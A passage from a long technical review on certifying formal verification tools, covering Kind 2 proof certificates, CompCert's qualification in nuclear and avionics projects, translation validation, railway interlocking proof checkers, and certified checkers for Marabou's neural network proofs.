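Wagner and colleagues also identify wider obstacles that affect this choice. Many research tools lack the documents that TQL-4 requires. Complex translations and optimisations make defects more likely, so users need a reliable record of known bugs. They add that most practising engineers do not understand soundness well and most developers of formal tools are unfamiliar with certification.

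### Kind 2's certificates since the study

Kind 2 still produces certificates. According to *Proof Certificates*, a page in the tool's documentation, cvc5 has replaced CVC4, and JKind still provides the second translation. By default, the proofs still have gaps, which are "trust" steps that the checker accepts without evidence. An option makes each gap smaller but probably increases the number of gaps. It also makes the proofs orders of magnitude larger, and they take longer to produce and check.

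According to the documentation, the LFSC checker prints "success" three times when it accepts the whole proof, including the translation part, and once if Kind 2 produced only the proof about the property. The checker's return code, the number other programs read to determine the outcome, is the same in both cases. A script that reads only this code would therefore not detect that the translation proof was missing.

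Kind 2's home page lists Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, as a funder. Wagner's *Automating Avionics Certification activities using Formal Methods* describes how the company also uses model checkers to automate peer review and generate test cases for crew alerts, flight controls and cockpit displays. Neither the 2017 paper nor Kind 2's documentation reports an aircraft project that earned certification credit with Check-It.

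### What carries over to neural network verifiers

The small saving suggests that a developer should not adopt certificates for a neural network verifier just to make one TQL-5 qualification cheaper. Frequent updates to the verifier are a better reason, since the Kind 2 package covered only version 1.0.1 of the tool with one version of Z3.

Some parts of the task are simpler for a neural network. A feed-forward network computes its output in one pass, so its certificate needs no induction. A checker for Marabou's format mainly confirms case splits, sums and a short list of lemmas, which might take fewer than 82 requirements. An applicant could work through a two-leaf example by hand in front of the authority, which may make the method easier to explain than Kind 2's chain.

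The translation problem remains, because Marabou also simplified its problems before it recorded a proof. Two independent programs could each translate the network file into equations, using separate libraries to read it. If neither program simplified the network, a third could compare the equations term by term. If the verifier had merged or removed neurons first, someone would have to prove that the original and simplified networks behave alike. Kind 2's drop from 80% to 60% shows that such a proof can fail even after the main proof has succeeded.

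Kind 2's "trust" steps, which correspond to the holes in Picid's proofs, were supposed to be temporary in 2016 but are still there by default, so a developer should not count on a later release to remove such gaps. The operational requirements for a neural network proof checker should state that it rejects any certificate with an unproved step, and the tests should include certificates that are valid except for one unproved step.

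## What do compilers show about checking output instead of trusting the tool?

A compiler's user can check its output on every run, or can show once that the compiler itself is reliable. Avionics developers usually leave the compiler unqualified and test the compiled software. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof. Its users instead qualified the compiler, with the proof as part of the evidence, for a nuclear engine controller by 2017 and for an airliner's computer in 2026. Two code generators are a closer parallel to proof certificates, because a separate program checks each of their outputs.

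### How Airbus uses a compiler it cannot qualify

A compiler translates source code, in a language such as C, into object code, the instructions a processor runs. The compiler falls under tool criterion 1 because its output goes into the aircraft. The main danger is miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces wrong object code from correct source code. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, cite studies that found bugs in every compiler they examined, including commercial ones.

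*Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* describes how Airbus dealt with this danger in its level A flight control software. Engineers draw the control laws as diagrams of standard symbols, such as filters and delays. A code generator that Airbus wrote and qualified turns the diagrams into C, and a purchased compiler turns the C into object code. Airbus doesn't know the compiler's inner workings well enough to qualify it, so it has to verify the output. The team may have only a few days to code and verify a million-line program, so it can't test all the object code after every change.

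Airbus therefore turns off the compiler's optimisations, so that each symbol always compiles to one of a few fixed patterns. Engineers test every pattern as thoroughly as DO-178B requires. After each compilation, an automatic inspection confirms that every symbol in the object code matches a tested pattern. Integration tests on the real flight computer further check the compiler, assembler and linker. This method reduces testing because many diagrams reuse the same symbols. The test program in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012) had about 3,600 diagrams but only 145 symbols.

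Code compiled without optimisation is slow. Adding two numbers takes two instructions to load them from memory, one to add them and one to store the result. An optimising compiler can often keep all three values in the processor's registers, which leaves only the addition. When Airbus compiled the 3,600 diagrams with CompCert, the worst-case running time of each task fell by 10.6% on average. In an earlier trial on a smaller program, the reduction was 12.0% with CompCert and 18.4% with all the purchased compiler's optimisations on. Airbus became interested in a proved compiler because it wanted faster code without losing confidence in that code, not because it expected qualification to be cheap.

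Optimisation also makes it harder to trace object code back to the source. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* explains that at level A the developer must do this tracing and perform extra verification on any code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to a source line. For example, some compilers insert array bounds checks.

### Translation validation

Airbus's pattern matching works only if the compiler is predictable. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed a more general check. After each run of a compiler or code generator, a separate automatic step tries to verify that the target program correctly implements the source program, so nobody has to prove anything about the compiler in advance.

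A three-line program shows how such a step can work. Both targets below come from optimising compilers, but one of the compilers has a bug:

```
source          correct target     faulty target
a = x + y       a = x + y          a = x + y
x = 5           x = 5              x = 5
b = x + y       b = 5 + y          b = a
```

The validator runs each program with symbolic starting values $x_0$ and $y_0$ for $x$ and $y$. The source ends with $a = x_0 + y_0$, $x = 5$ and $b = 5 + y_0$. The correct target ends with the same three expressions, so the validator accepts it. The faulty compiler reused the first result of `x + y` for the second occurrence, even though $x$ changes in between. Its target ends with $b = x_0 + y_0$, so the validator rejects it. A test starting with $x = 5$ would have missed the bug, but the symbolic comparison covers every starting value.

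A validator can also reject a correct translation. If the compiler had written `b = y + 5` and the validator had no rule about the order of addition, it would treat the two expressions as different, and the developer would have to recompile with that optimisation off. Like the validator, a proof checker can reject a correct result but does not accept a wrong one. Loops are harder, because the validator has to find a relation between the two programs that stays true on every pass, much like the inductive invariants in Kind 2's certificates.

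A 2026 course at the University of Washington traces the method from Pnueli and colleagues to Necula, who extended it in 2000 to the optimiser of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. Necula tried it on realistic programs, including GCC itself and the Linux kernel. The course also compares validation with proving an optimisation correct in advance. Validation must be repeated at every compilation and covers one input and one output, whereas a proof is done once and covers a whole class of inputs.

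A validator in this basic form receives two programs and has to find an argument that they agree. A neural network certificate already contains the argument, so its checker has less to do.

### Validators that are themselves proved correct

Translation validation moves trust from the compiler to the validator, which can also have bugs. Researchers can remove that weakness by proving once that whenever the validator accepts a source and a target, the two behave the same way. The optimiser can then use any method, and its developers can rewrite it without redoing the proof. Tristan and Leroy did this for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to reduce the time the processor spends waiting.

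Bedin França and colleagues expected this approach to give the same guarantee as directly proving an optimisation correct, but with less effort. They had in mind optimisations guided by worst-case running time, which seemed difficult to prove correct directly. They were less hopeful about validation on a wider scope, which Rival had tried, because such a tool seemed more complex to qualify and to turn into an industrial product. Their 2012 assessment is an early sign that an approach that takes less effort to prove is not necessarily easier to certify.

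### What CompCert proves and what it validates

CompCert contains both direct proofs and validated steps. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) describe a chain of 20 passes that takes a C program through 11 intermediate languages. They wrote a formal semantics for each language, which is a mathematical definition of what every program in that language does. They then proved that each pass from the compiler's internal form of C down to assembly language preserves program behaviour, meaning whether the program finishes, fails or runs forever, and its sequence of inputs and outputs. These proofs combine into one theorem about the whole chain. The development took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs (since renamed Rocq).

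The theorem lets CompCert choose any order of evaluation that C permits. It also doesn't restrict how CompCert handles undefined behaviour, such as a write to the third element of a two-element array. CompCert might remove that write as useless. If the write stays, it could overwrite the return address, with unpredictable results. A user who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to show by other means that the source code has no undefined behaviour.

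Register allocation is the most important optimisation in CompCert. It decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, and finding the best choice is so hard that compilers rely on heuristics. Since version 2.0, released in June 2013, CompCert has used unproved code to propose an allocation and a proved validator to check it before compilation continues. The validator would reject an allocation that put two variables in the same register while the program still needed both values.

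Technically, this is very close to a verifier with a proof checker, because nobody has to trust the search. The resemblance is weaker for certification, because the heuristic and its validator are parts of one program, and a developer who qualifies CompCert qualifies both together.

Leroy and colleagues list three things that the proof does not cover:

- whether the formal definitions of C and assembly language are right;
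- the parsing phase, which reads the C text and builds the compiler's internal form of it (although the parser itself has a proof);
- assembling and linking, which turn the assembly code into an executable file.

They recommend a conventional test suite for all three. They consider parsing well suited to testing because it involves only local changes and no optimisation.

### How Valex checks the executable

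CompCert leaves assembling and linking to outside tools, such as those that come with GCC. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, supplies a translation validator called Valex to check their work. Leroy and colleagues explain the procedure. CompCert first saves its own internal version of the assembly code in a separate file. Valex reads that file and the finished executable, and disassembles the executable to recover its instructions. It then makes several comparisons:

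- Every function that CompCert compiled and kept must appear in the executable, with matching instructions and arguments. One assembly instruction may correspond to several machine instructions.
- Every variable must have the right size and starting value.
- Every name must have an address, and all uses of a name must refer to the same address.
- Functions and variables must be in the intended sections of the file.

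Suppose the linker placed a variable called `speed` at one address but left one instruction pointing to a different address. Each instruction could look valid by itself, but comparing the addresses would expose the mistake.

Valex has no correctness proof. When the descriptions of it were published, it supported only the PowerPC processor family and two sets of assembling and linking tools. It can be fairly simple because assembling is close to a one-to-one translation. Comparing C source with optimised object code would be far more difficult, and CompCert's proof makes that comparison unnecessary.

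### What the proof is worth in a qualification

In April 2015, before any of the qualifications, CompCert's lead developer gave a talk, *How much is CompCert's proof worth, qualification-wise?* (Leroy, 2015), on how the proof might fit DO-330. Leroy had discussed the question with two aircraft manufacturers but called the talk speculation. He noted that nobody had attempted to qualify a C compiler and that doing so might not make economic sense.

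DO-330 expects a developer to refine a tool's requirements in stages and to verify each stage against the one before. Leroy proposed this correspondence:

| DO-330 item | In CompCert | How to verify it against the item above |
|---|---|---|
| Tool operational requirements | English prose | (starting point) |
| Tool requirements | Formal specifications in Coq | People review and test them |
| Low-level tool requirements | The compiler, written as a program in Coq | Coq checks the proof |
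| Source code | A program in the language OCaml | Coq generates it automatically |

The proof makes the tool requirements much shorter. They must define C, assembly language and what it means to preserve behaviour, but they need not mention the intermediate languages, the optimisations or the analyses that support the optimisations. Qualifying an ordinary optimising compiler would require specifying and verifying all of these.

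The remaining steps need people or tests. Leroy expected the most trouble at the top of the table, where someone has to confirm that the formal definition of C agrees with the official standard, which he called "a mess". The definition takes about 2,500 lines of Coq, plus 5,000 for supporting theories, and a reviewer would have to know both Coq and the C standard very well. To make the definition testable, the CompCert team wrote an interpreter that runs C programs according to it, and proved that the interpreter follows it faithfully. Testers can generate random programs and compare the results from the interpreter, CompCert and GCC. The interpreter is much easier to test than a compiler because it performs no optimisations.

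Coq's generation of OCaml code, at the bottom of the table, had few users and no real test suite. The generated code was also too long to review manually, at about 30,000 lines plus 20,000 for the parser. In 2016, Leroy and colleagues were experimenting with running CompCert inside Coq to avoid the generated code. This was much slower, but they thought it was fast enough to check the results of selected normal runs.

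A proved checker for neural network certificates would divide the work similarly. The proof could verify the checker's algorithm, but people would still have to confirm that the formal definition of the network and the property is correct. That definition should be far shorter than a definition of C. Weighted sums and ReLU have nothing like C's undefined behaviour, though the rounding in the deployed network would need separate treatment.

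### The nuclear qualification at MTU Friedrichshafen

MTU builds diesel engines for the emergency generators that power reactor control and cooling in nuclear plants if the electrical grid fails. A digital control unit keeps the engine at the demanded speed, or keeps it stopped when the operator requires. Its software must comply with IEC 60880, the standard for the most safety-critical category of software in nuclear plants. Kästner and colleagues, who include MTU engineers, released their account of the qualification in November 2017.

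MTU had previously used a commercial compiler with its optimisations turned off. New bugs kept appearing, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code. Once the supplier stopped supporting a version, MTU could pay for information about later bugs or pay to qualify a newer version, and it found neither satisfactory.

The company's rules for critical tools call for a structured development process, a good record with users, and validation. To apply them to CompCert, MTU divided the route from C to the executable into parts and gave each its own evidence:

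| Part | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing of the C files | GCC | A test suite tailored to the features MTU allows |
| Parsing | CompCert | A publicly available validation suite |
| Optimisation and code generation | CompCert | The correctness proof |
| Absence of undefined behaviour | Astrée, a program analyser | A sound analysis of the source code |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Its record in use, the validation suite and Valex |

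MTU also qualified Astrée and Valex, the two tools that supplied evidence about the others. GCC's assembler and linker are the closest parallel in this case to a neural network verifier with a proof checker, because Valex checks their output. MTU still qualified Valex, as section 12.2 of DO-178C would also have required, and kept the older arguments from experience and testing.

The proof replaced conventional evidence for the optimisations, which are especially difficult to qualify by testing, so MTU could turn optimisation on. The computed worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and the stack memory needed fell by about 40%.

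MTU still ran functional tests on the compiled software, first on the target hardware in a simulated environment and then on a real engine. Together, these tests covered every functional requirement. Kästner and colleagues argue that a proved compiler can reduce the testing of object code, but they report no functional test that MTU dropped for this reason. They do not name the assessor or list the documents that MTU submitted.

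The scope was also narrow because MTU's programmers used a small subset of C with mostly integer arithmetic. CompCert required only one change to the source code. For more than five years, it had handled all the C features MTU used, which is a long record by research standards.

### The avionics qualification for the ATR 42 and 72

AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that CompCert completed its qualification at the beginning of the year for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. AbsInt and the CompCert project describe this as the first time anyone could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler in critical avionics software. The project called the qualification "a huge effort" and said AbsInt had developed it with guidance from Airbus.

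The credit is for property preservation under DO-333, which means showing that the object code keeps the properties of the source. Airbus had earlier shown this on other aircraft by analysing the compiler's output. With CompCert, the compiler's correctness proof supports the claim, even for optimised code. A developer who has proved that the C code meets its low-level requirements can then drop some of the object-code tests for those requirements and for robustness.

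AbsInt describes in general terms the tests that such proofs can replace, but does not list the ones that the developers of the ATR computer dropped. Some testing would have remained, since DO-333 still requires tests to show that the program is compatible with its hardware. AbsInt also does not say in the announcement how the project covered assembling and linking, or whether it used Valex.

AbsInt mentions a qualification support kit but doesn't give the tool qualification level, software level or certification authority. A criterion 1 tool needs at least TQL-4, however, so the work must have gone well beyond TQL-5, which fits the project's description of the effort. CompCert's first public release was in March 2008, almost 18 years before a user could claim this credit in aviation.

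### Why CompCert is not a precedent for an unqualified verifier

In both cases the users still had to qualify CompCert, and its proof served as evidence about the compiler. AdaCore describes qualification as a replacement for systematically verifying a tool's output. Certificates for neural networks reverse this, because a program checks every "holds" verdict and nobody examines the verifier itself.

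Airbus considered both routes from the start. Bedin França and colleagues called qualifying the compiler the most direct approach but expected it to be arduous, because level A standards go far beyond compiler developers' usual practice. The alternative was to use CompCert's correctness proofs in additional automatic analyses, which would show that it had compiled a given program correctly without the need to qualify the whole compiler. Airbus was still discussing this option when the paper appeared. The ATR project eventually chose to qualify the compiler.

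The CompCert precedent therefore best supports proving a tool correct once, which Komendantskaya considers close to infeasible for a mature neural network verifier. It also helps the developer of a proof checker, who has to qualify the checker anyway and can now cite an avionics project in which a machine-checked proof contributed to a tool's qualification. But the CompCert record contains no case of an authority accepting an unqualified tool because a program had checked its output.

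### Two code generators with separate checkers

Code generators offer better examples of that arrangement. ASTERIOS is a set of tools for designing and running safety-critical real-time software. *ASTERIOS Checker* presents a certification strategy in which a separate program, qualified under DO-330, automatically verifies the output of the relatively complex ASTERIOS code generator, so that developers can use the generator in systems at the highest level of certification. The strategy matches the first row of Pothon's table, which includes a drop to TQL-5 that a neural network verifier would not get from its checker. The tool's developers advocate this strategy, which is weaker evidence than a record of its successful use in an aircraft project.

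The nuclear industry has an example with a checker simple enough to explain in full. Framatome's TELEPERM XS is a platform for control and safety systems in nuclear plants. Engineers specify a system by connecting ready-made function blocks in a diagram, choosing from more than 100 qualified types. A generator turns the diagram into C code that consists almost entirely of calls to these blocks and of assignments that carry signals between them. In a paper for the SafeComp conference in 2026, Kreckel and Bérard, in *Certified Translation in TXS Core*, describe a program that compares each diagram with the generated code and confirms three things:

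- The diagram and the code contain the same blocks.
- They contain the same signals, with the same sources and destinations.
- For every signal, the code runs the source block before the destination block.

For example, a diagram might have a sensor block that feeds a filter, which feeds an alarm. If the code called the alarm before the filter, it would contain all the right blocks and connections, but the alarm would use the filter's value from the previous cycle, typically 50 milliseconds earlier. The check on the order of calls would catch this. Because each block is already qualified and the diagram has no loops, the three checks together establish that the code does what the diagram specifies.

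The checker has been part of the platform since version 4.0. Framatome made it as different from the generator as possible, down to the programming language, to exclude faults common to both. FAQ D.7 recommends the same kind of difference in aviation. The case shows that the method works in an industrial product, but Kreckel and Bérard do not say whether Framatome also qualified the generator, so it is unclear how much credit the check received by itself.

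From version 4.5, Framatome has used CompCert to compile the generated C, so one product now has a checked first stage and a proved second stage. Framatome wanted faster code, because the generated programs contain thousands of small copying operations in a row, and CompCert's code for them was about twice as large and slow as GCC's. In a research version of CompCert, Bérard added an optimisation that merges neighbouring copies, which made these sections 1.9 times smaller and faster on average. Each step of the optimisation needed a correctness proof. By contrast, Framatome can change its code generator without changing the checker, as long as the form of the generated code stays the same.

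Kreckel and Bérard write that, even with both stages in place, formal verification of the translation cannot replace comprehensive validation of the final system. They see its main value as justifying the model checking and simulation that engineers run on the diagrams.

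## Have railway assessors accepted checked proofs?

Certifiers have accepted automatic proof tools for the most safety-critical railway signalling software, and in at least one of these tools a separate program checks every proof. But the argument for accepting that tool also rests on how its developers built it and on safeguards around the translation of the software. None of the railway cases shows an assessor relying on a proof checker alone and disregarding the solver.

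### Interlockings and their safety rules

An interlocking is the system that controls the signals and switches on a stretch of railway so that it never gives two trains conflicting routes. Most of it is simple logic. For example, a signal may turn green only if the switches along its route are in the right position and no conflicting signal is green. Many interlockings are industrial controllers programmed in ladder logic, a graphical language whose lines ("rungs") work much like Boolean equations (James, Moller and Roggenbach). *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 328 papers, about two fifths of which studied interlockings, far more than any other railway system.

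Engineers usually write one generic rule for each kind of object, and a tool copies it for every signal, switch and route at a given station. They can write the safety requirements in the same generic way. Nicolas Breton and Yoann Fonteneau of the French company Systerel recommend three main requirements in a chapter of *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Pinger and Romanovsky, 2016):

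- No part of the track is within reach of two trains at once.
- No train can reach a switch that is in the wrong position.
- No train with permission to run at full speed can reach a reduced-speed zone.

Each new track layout needs its own proof, but the tool fills in the generic requirements from the station's data and runs the proof automatically.

Railway standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which depends on how likely failures are and how much damage they could do, according to SYSGO's *EN 50128 / EN 50657*. All the projects described here aim for SIL 4, the most demanding level.

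### Tool classes in EN 50128 and EN 50716

EN 50128 is the European standard for railway control and protection software. It sorts tools into three classes, which AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* sets out along with the evidence for each:

| Class | What a fault in the tool could do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Affect neither the verification nor the executable program | Identification of the tool |
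| T2 | Make a verification result wrong | Also a justification for using the tool, a specification or manual, and version control |
| T3 | Put an error into the executable program | Also evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

A model checker or a neural network verifier would be in T2, along with test managers and programs that analyse source code. T2 covers roughly the tools that aviation puts under criteria 2 and 3, but a tool stays in T2 even if the developer uses its result to justify dropping other activities.

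The stated objective of these rules is to show that tool failures cannot affect safety in a way "undetected by technical and/or organisational measures outside the tool". A proof checker is a technical measure outside the solver, so it fits this wording well. But the rules classify a tool only by what a fault in it could do, and they have no separate class for a tool whose output another program checks. The checker would also be in T2, because it could miss an error.

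EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128, keeps the T2 class. TÜV SÜD's *Certificate No. Z10 084753 0006 Rev. 02* approves a suite of conventional testing tools as T2 under the new standard, so a T2 certificate does not by itself show that the assessor examined any proofs.

### From Paris Metro line 3bis to Prover Certifier

The idea of using proof evidence at SIL 4 dates back to at least 2008. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008) proved that an existing interlocking on line 3bis of the Paris Metro prevented derailments and collisions (*Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*). They restated these two goals in terms of the control system's inputs and outputs, then translated them into the internal language of Prover iLock Verifier, a commercial proof engine.

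For this project, the engine gained features for producing certified proofs, which engineers could use instead of testing when qualifying an interlocking at SIL 4. Decades of experience had shown that intensive testing was very safe but very expensive. The project is good evidence that railway engineers wanted checked proofs for certification, but weaker evidence that assessors accepted them, because engineers can design a proof for qualification without an assessor accepting it.

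Prover Technology, the engine's supplier, now sells Prover Certifier, a tool for the final safety verification of signalling software. UNIFE's *PROVER Technology AB*, an entry in the rail industry association's catalogue, reports that the German certification body TÜV NORD has certified the tool as T2 for SIL 4 applications under EN 50128 and EN 50716. Customers can cite this certificate in their own safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

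*Interlocking Design Automation Using Prover Trident* (Borälv, 2018) describes the process around such a tool. Prover's software helps engineers generate the interlocking, and an independent set of verification tools then checks the design, the source code and the compiled binary. Most proofs about neural networks, by contrast, cover only the mathematical model. The supplier claims in Railway Technology that Prover Certifier minimises the need for testing and code review.

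The UNIFE entry lists Prover Certifier itself as the certified product and doesn't mention a separate proof checker. The certificate therefore shows that an assessor will accept automated proof at SIL 4, but not how much that decision depended on checking the proofs. A developer of neural network software could cite it as a precedent for formal verification, but not for leaving the verifier unqualified.

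### How the Systerel Smart Solver protects its results

Systerel has published much more about its own model checker, the Systerel Smart Solver (S3). A translator turns the design or code into a model written in a language called HLL. A second program, the expander, then rewrites this model in Boolean logic, using only the operators "not", "implies" and "is equivalent to". Finally, a SAT solver looks for a violation of the safety requirements.

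Breton and Fonteneau used a hazard analysis to find every place where a bug could lead S3 to "prove" a false property. They identified the solver, the translation of the system, and the step that combines the system with its safety requirements.

When the S3 solver proves a property, it writes a proof log. Each step in the log uses resolution, which combines two statements and removes a term that appears in one and is negated in the other. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "(not A) or C". A separate checker confirms that the log starts from the model S3 received, that every deduction is correct, and that the log proves all the properties.

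Systerel uses two translators, written by independent teams in different programming languages. *D4.3.1 Final V&V report* (Behrens, Hungar and colleagues, 2014) gives C and OCaml as examples. Where possible, one translator starts from the design and the other from the code. Two independent expanders then reduce their output to Boolean form.

Another program, the equivalence constructor, joins the two Boolean models into one that gives both the same inputs and compares their outputs. S3 then tries to prove by induction that the outputs always agree, and the checker verifies that proof too. Kind 2 compares two translations in a similar way, but only requires them to agree on the property. When one translator starts from the design and the other from the code, the equivalence proof also shows that the code generator worked correctly on this system, which makes it a form of translation validation.

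**Combining the system and its requirements.** The two expanders each process the complete problem, and S3 proves that their results are equivalent before analysing one of them.

*Integrated Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Software* (Ge, Jenn and colleagues, 2017) identifies the equivalence constructor and the proof checker as the most critical components. Systerel developed both to the highest integrity levels. Supporters of proof certificates recommend this division of effort.

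Systerel still documented the rest of S3. Breton and Fonteneau write that the tools in the set had a full record of specification, design and validation, as well as quality and verification activities. They credit this process, together with the checker and the double translation, with making S3 suitable as a verification tool, and report that it "has already been successfully used" as a T2 tool under EN 50128. This is the nearest railway precedent for a checked neural network proof, though the account comes from the supplier. It supports using a checker as part of a well-documented tool chain, and most research verifiers would need a lot of extra work to match that.

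The method works on industrial problems. Breton and Fonteneau applied S3 to a metro interlocking for a large test station with 249 routes, 199 signals and 69 switches. The interlocking's code contained 10,801 Boolean equations and 712 timers. Ge and colleagues report that S3 routinely handles models with ten million variables.

### The Swansea and Siemens checker for Z3

Swansea University and the signalling company Siemens Mobility are building a checker whose own correctness has a machine-checked proof. They have worked together on interlocking verification since 2007. Their Ladder Logic Verifier translates an interlocking and the negation of a safety property into logic and passes them to Z3, a widely used SMT solver. If Z3 finds no solution, the property holds and Z3 can write a proof log.

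Bryant, Setzer and colleagues, in *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, explain that most of the reasoning in this log uses a rule called reverse unit propagation (RUP). Suppose a single switch serves two routes, with signal A protecting one and signal B the other. Let P mean that the switch is set for A's route. The interlocking has two rules:

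```
1.  not A, or P        (A is green only if the switch is set for A)
2.  not B, or not P    (B is green only if the switch is set for B)
```

The log lists "not A, or not B" as a consequence of the rules, meaning that the signals are never green together. The checker tests this by assuming the opposite, that A and B are both green. Rule 1 then forces P to be true and rule 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so the checker accepts the claim. The log is short because it doesn't have to record the intermediate steps.

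RUP works only on lists of alternatives like these, so Z3 first has to rewrite other formulas in that form. The log records the rewriting as Tseitin steps, a typical one being "a is false, or b is false, or a-and-b is true". Each step is true whatever the values of a and b, so the checker only has to confirm that it matches one of eight permitted patterns.

The researchers wrote the RUP checker and proved it correct in Rocq, then used Rocq to generate an OCaml program from it. They ran the program on 19 logs from an industrial interlocking with 75,000 variables and 12,000 rungs, and it accepted all of them. Six were inductive proofs, which cover any number of operating cycles, and took an average of 2 minutes 50 seconds to check. The other 13 were bounded proofs, which rule out a violation only within a fixed number of cycles, and took an average of 7 hours 50 minutes. The bounded logs had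 more than 500,000 steps each, compared with about 29,000 for the inductive ones. The Ladder Logic Verifier uses bounded proofs, the weaker kind, only when induction fails.

In that version, the Rocq proof covered only the RUP steps. The researchers had proved the Tseitin rules correct in a prototype written in Agda, another proof assistant, but the generated program did not yet check those steps fully. *Formal Assurance for Railway Interlockings* (Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by proving all eight patterns in Rocq. The new version averaged 45 seconds on the inductive logs and 13 hours 14 minutes on the bounded ones.

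The proof does not cover two steps. First, the checker accepts the log's starting assumptions without checking them, because they are supposed to be the clauses that Z3 received. If Z3 logged an assumption that was not in its input, the rest of the proof could be valid but concern the wrong interlocking. S3's checker guards against this by comparing the log with the model. Second, the translation from ladder logic is unverified, and verifying it is one of the team's long-term goals.

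Bryant and colleagues had to use Z3, their industrial partner's choice, because of its certification status, even though an independent checker would examine its proofs. A sound checker makes the solver's record irrelevant in principle, but the partner already had a certification framework built around particular tools and formats. The checker had to fit into that framework, and the team could not find an existing checker that did.

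This checker is not yet certified to SIL 4, though that is the goal. In the proposed process, an interlocking goes on to industrial testing only after the checker has accepted its proof, so that faults can be caught before weeks of testing begin. The line 3bis team, by contrast, intended proof to replace such tests.

### Why neural networks are harder

S3's double translation, like Kind 2's, could work for neural networks almost unchanged. The proofs would be harder to adapt, because an interlocking consists of true/false values, whereas a neural network computes with fractions.

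Ge and colleagues extended S3, a Boolean tool, to handle floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, by turning each operation into a logic circuit. They tested it on a small aircraft program that combines readings from three sensors. S3 proved the main step of the program's stability property in 5 minutes with 32-bit numbers, but ran out of time with 64-bit numbers. With a different SAT solver, the 64-bit proof took 9 hours 32 minutes. An ACAS Xu network performs about 13,000 multiplications for each input, so this approach is unlikely to work even for networks that researchers now consider small.

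Marabou's certificates avoid the problem by using real arithmetic and Farkas vectors, but they do not cover rounding in the deployed network. The Swansea team plans to add Farkas rules to its checker so that it can handle arithmetic as well as Boolean logic. That would bring a checker designed for railway certification much closer to handling the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

Railways also have the advantage of written safety rules. In Britain, Network Rail publishes signalling principles based on operating procedures, past incidents and design rules. Engineers can write a principle such as "two incompatible signals are never open together" as one generic formula and apply it to every pair of signals at every station. Behrens and colleagues note that with a certified tool, only this generic specification needs review.

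The developer of a collision-avoidance network could come close to this arrangement by agreeing a fixed set of properties with the authority, then producing and checking new certificates each time the network is retrained. For a network that recognises runways or pedestrians in camera images, nobody has a comparable rulebook to translate into properties.

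## How are the existing checkers for neural network proofs built?

Marabou, the first verifier to produce certificates, comes with a fast checker that uses rounded arithmetic and has no correctness proof. A second checker for the same certificates, written in the theorem prover Imandra, uses exact arithmetic and has a correctness proof for its main algorithm. It is about 900 to 8,000 times slower, and the largest network used to test the proved version has 137 ReLU neurons. A few other programs check proofs from faster verifiers or calculate guaranteed bounds themselves.

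### Marabou's own checker

Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in 2022, together with the version of Marabou that produces them. The checker confirms that the query (the network and the negated property) matches the root of the proof tree, then follows each branch down, updating its list of equations and bounds at every split.

The checker is a C++ program, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as part of Marabou. Like Marabou, it uses floating-point numbers, but it is less exposed to rounding errors. Marabou's simplex algorithm repeatedly divides equations by their coefficients, and dividing by 0.000001 multiplies any earlier error by a million. The checker never divides, and it returns to the recorded equations at each leaf, so errors do not build up from one leaf to the next. For these reasons, Isac and colleagues proposed treating it as trusted code.

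On the ACAS Xu problems, checking took 66.5% less time than solving on average, although a typical certificate had about 13,000 leaves.

Komendantskaya points out that this checker has no formal guarantee of correctness. A programming mistake or rounding error could make it accept a faulty proof, and the Imandra checker is an attempt to rule out both.

### The Imandra checker

Imandra is both a programming language, based on a subset of OCaml, and a theorem prover, so a developer can run a program and prove theorems about that same program. A proof about a C++ program would normally concern a separate mathematical model, which might differ from the code.

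*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version. The checker reads Marabou's certificates from a file in JSON, a text format, and rebuilds the tree. It uses the Zarith library for arithmetic, which keeps as many digits as each number needs. Users can skip the checks on lemmas, which saves time but leaves part of the proof unchecked. At that stage the team had proved only basic facts of linear algebra about the code, such as how a dot product changes when one of its vectors is scaled.

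*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents the final version, which adds the main theorem: if the checker accepts a certificate, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root. Komendantskaya calls the checker the first certified one for neural network verification.

**The leaves.** The proof starts with the Farkas lemma. From the multipliers at a leaf, the checker builds the combined equation and then adds the bounds that make every variable cancel. At the active leaf of the worked example, the multipliers (1, 1, −1) gave $x - k - y + a = 0$. The bounds at that leaf include $x \le 1$, $k \ge 1$, $y \ge 0.25$ and $a \le 0$, and each of them becomes a bracket that cannot be negative:

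$$(x - k - y + a) + (1 - x) + (k - 1) + (y - 0.25) + (0 - a) = -0.25$$

For any solution, the first bracket would be zero and the others zero or more, so the total could not be negative. But the variables cancel and the total is −0.25, so there is no solution.

The team proved this step in Imandra with two main lemmas. One shows that a valid certificate always evaluates to a negative number, and the other shows that a solution would make the certificate's value zero or more. With its supporting lemmas, the proof is nearly 200 lines long. There were earlier machine-checked proofs of the Farkas lemma, but some relied on large matrix libraries. Desmartin and colleagues instead used linear expressions, which Imandra can handle with less human help. Linking these expressions back to Marabou's tables of equations and bounds took more human guidance.

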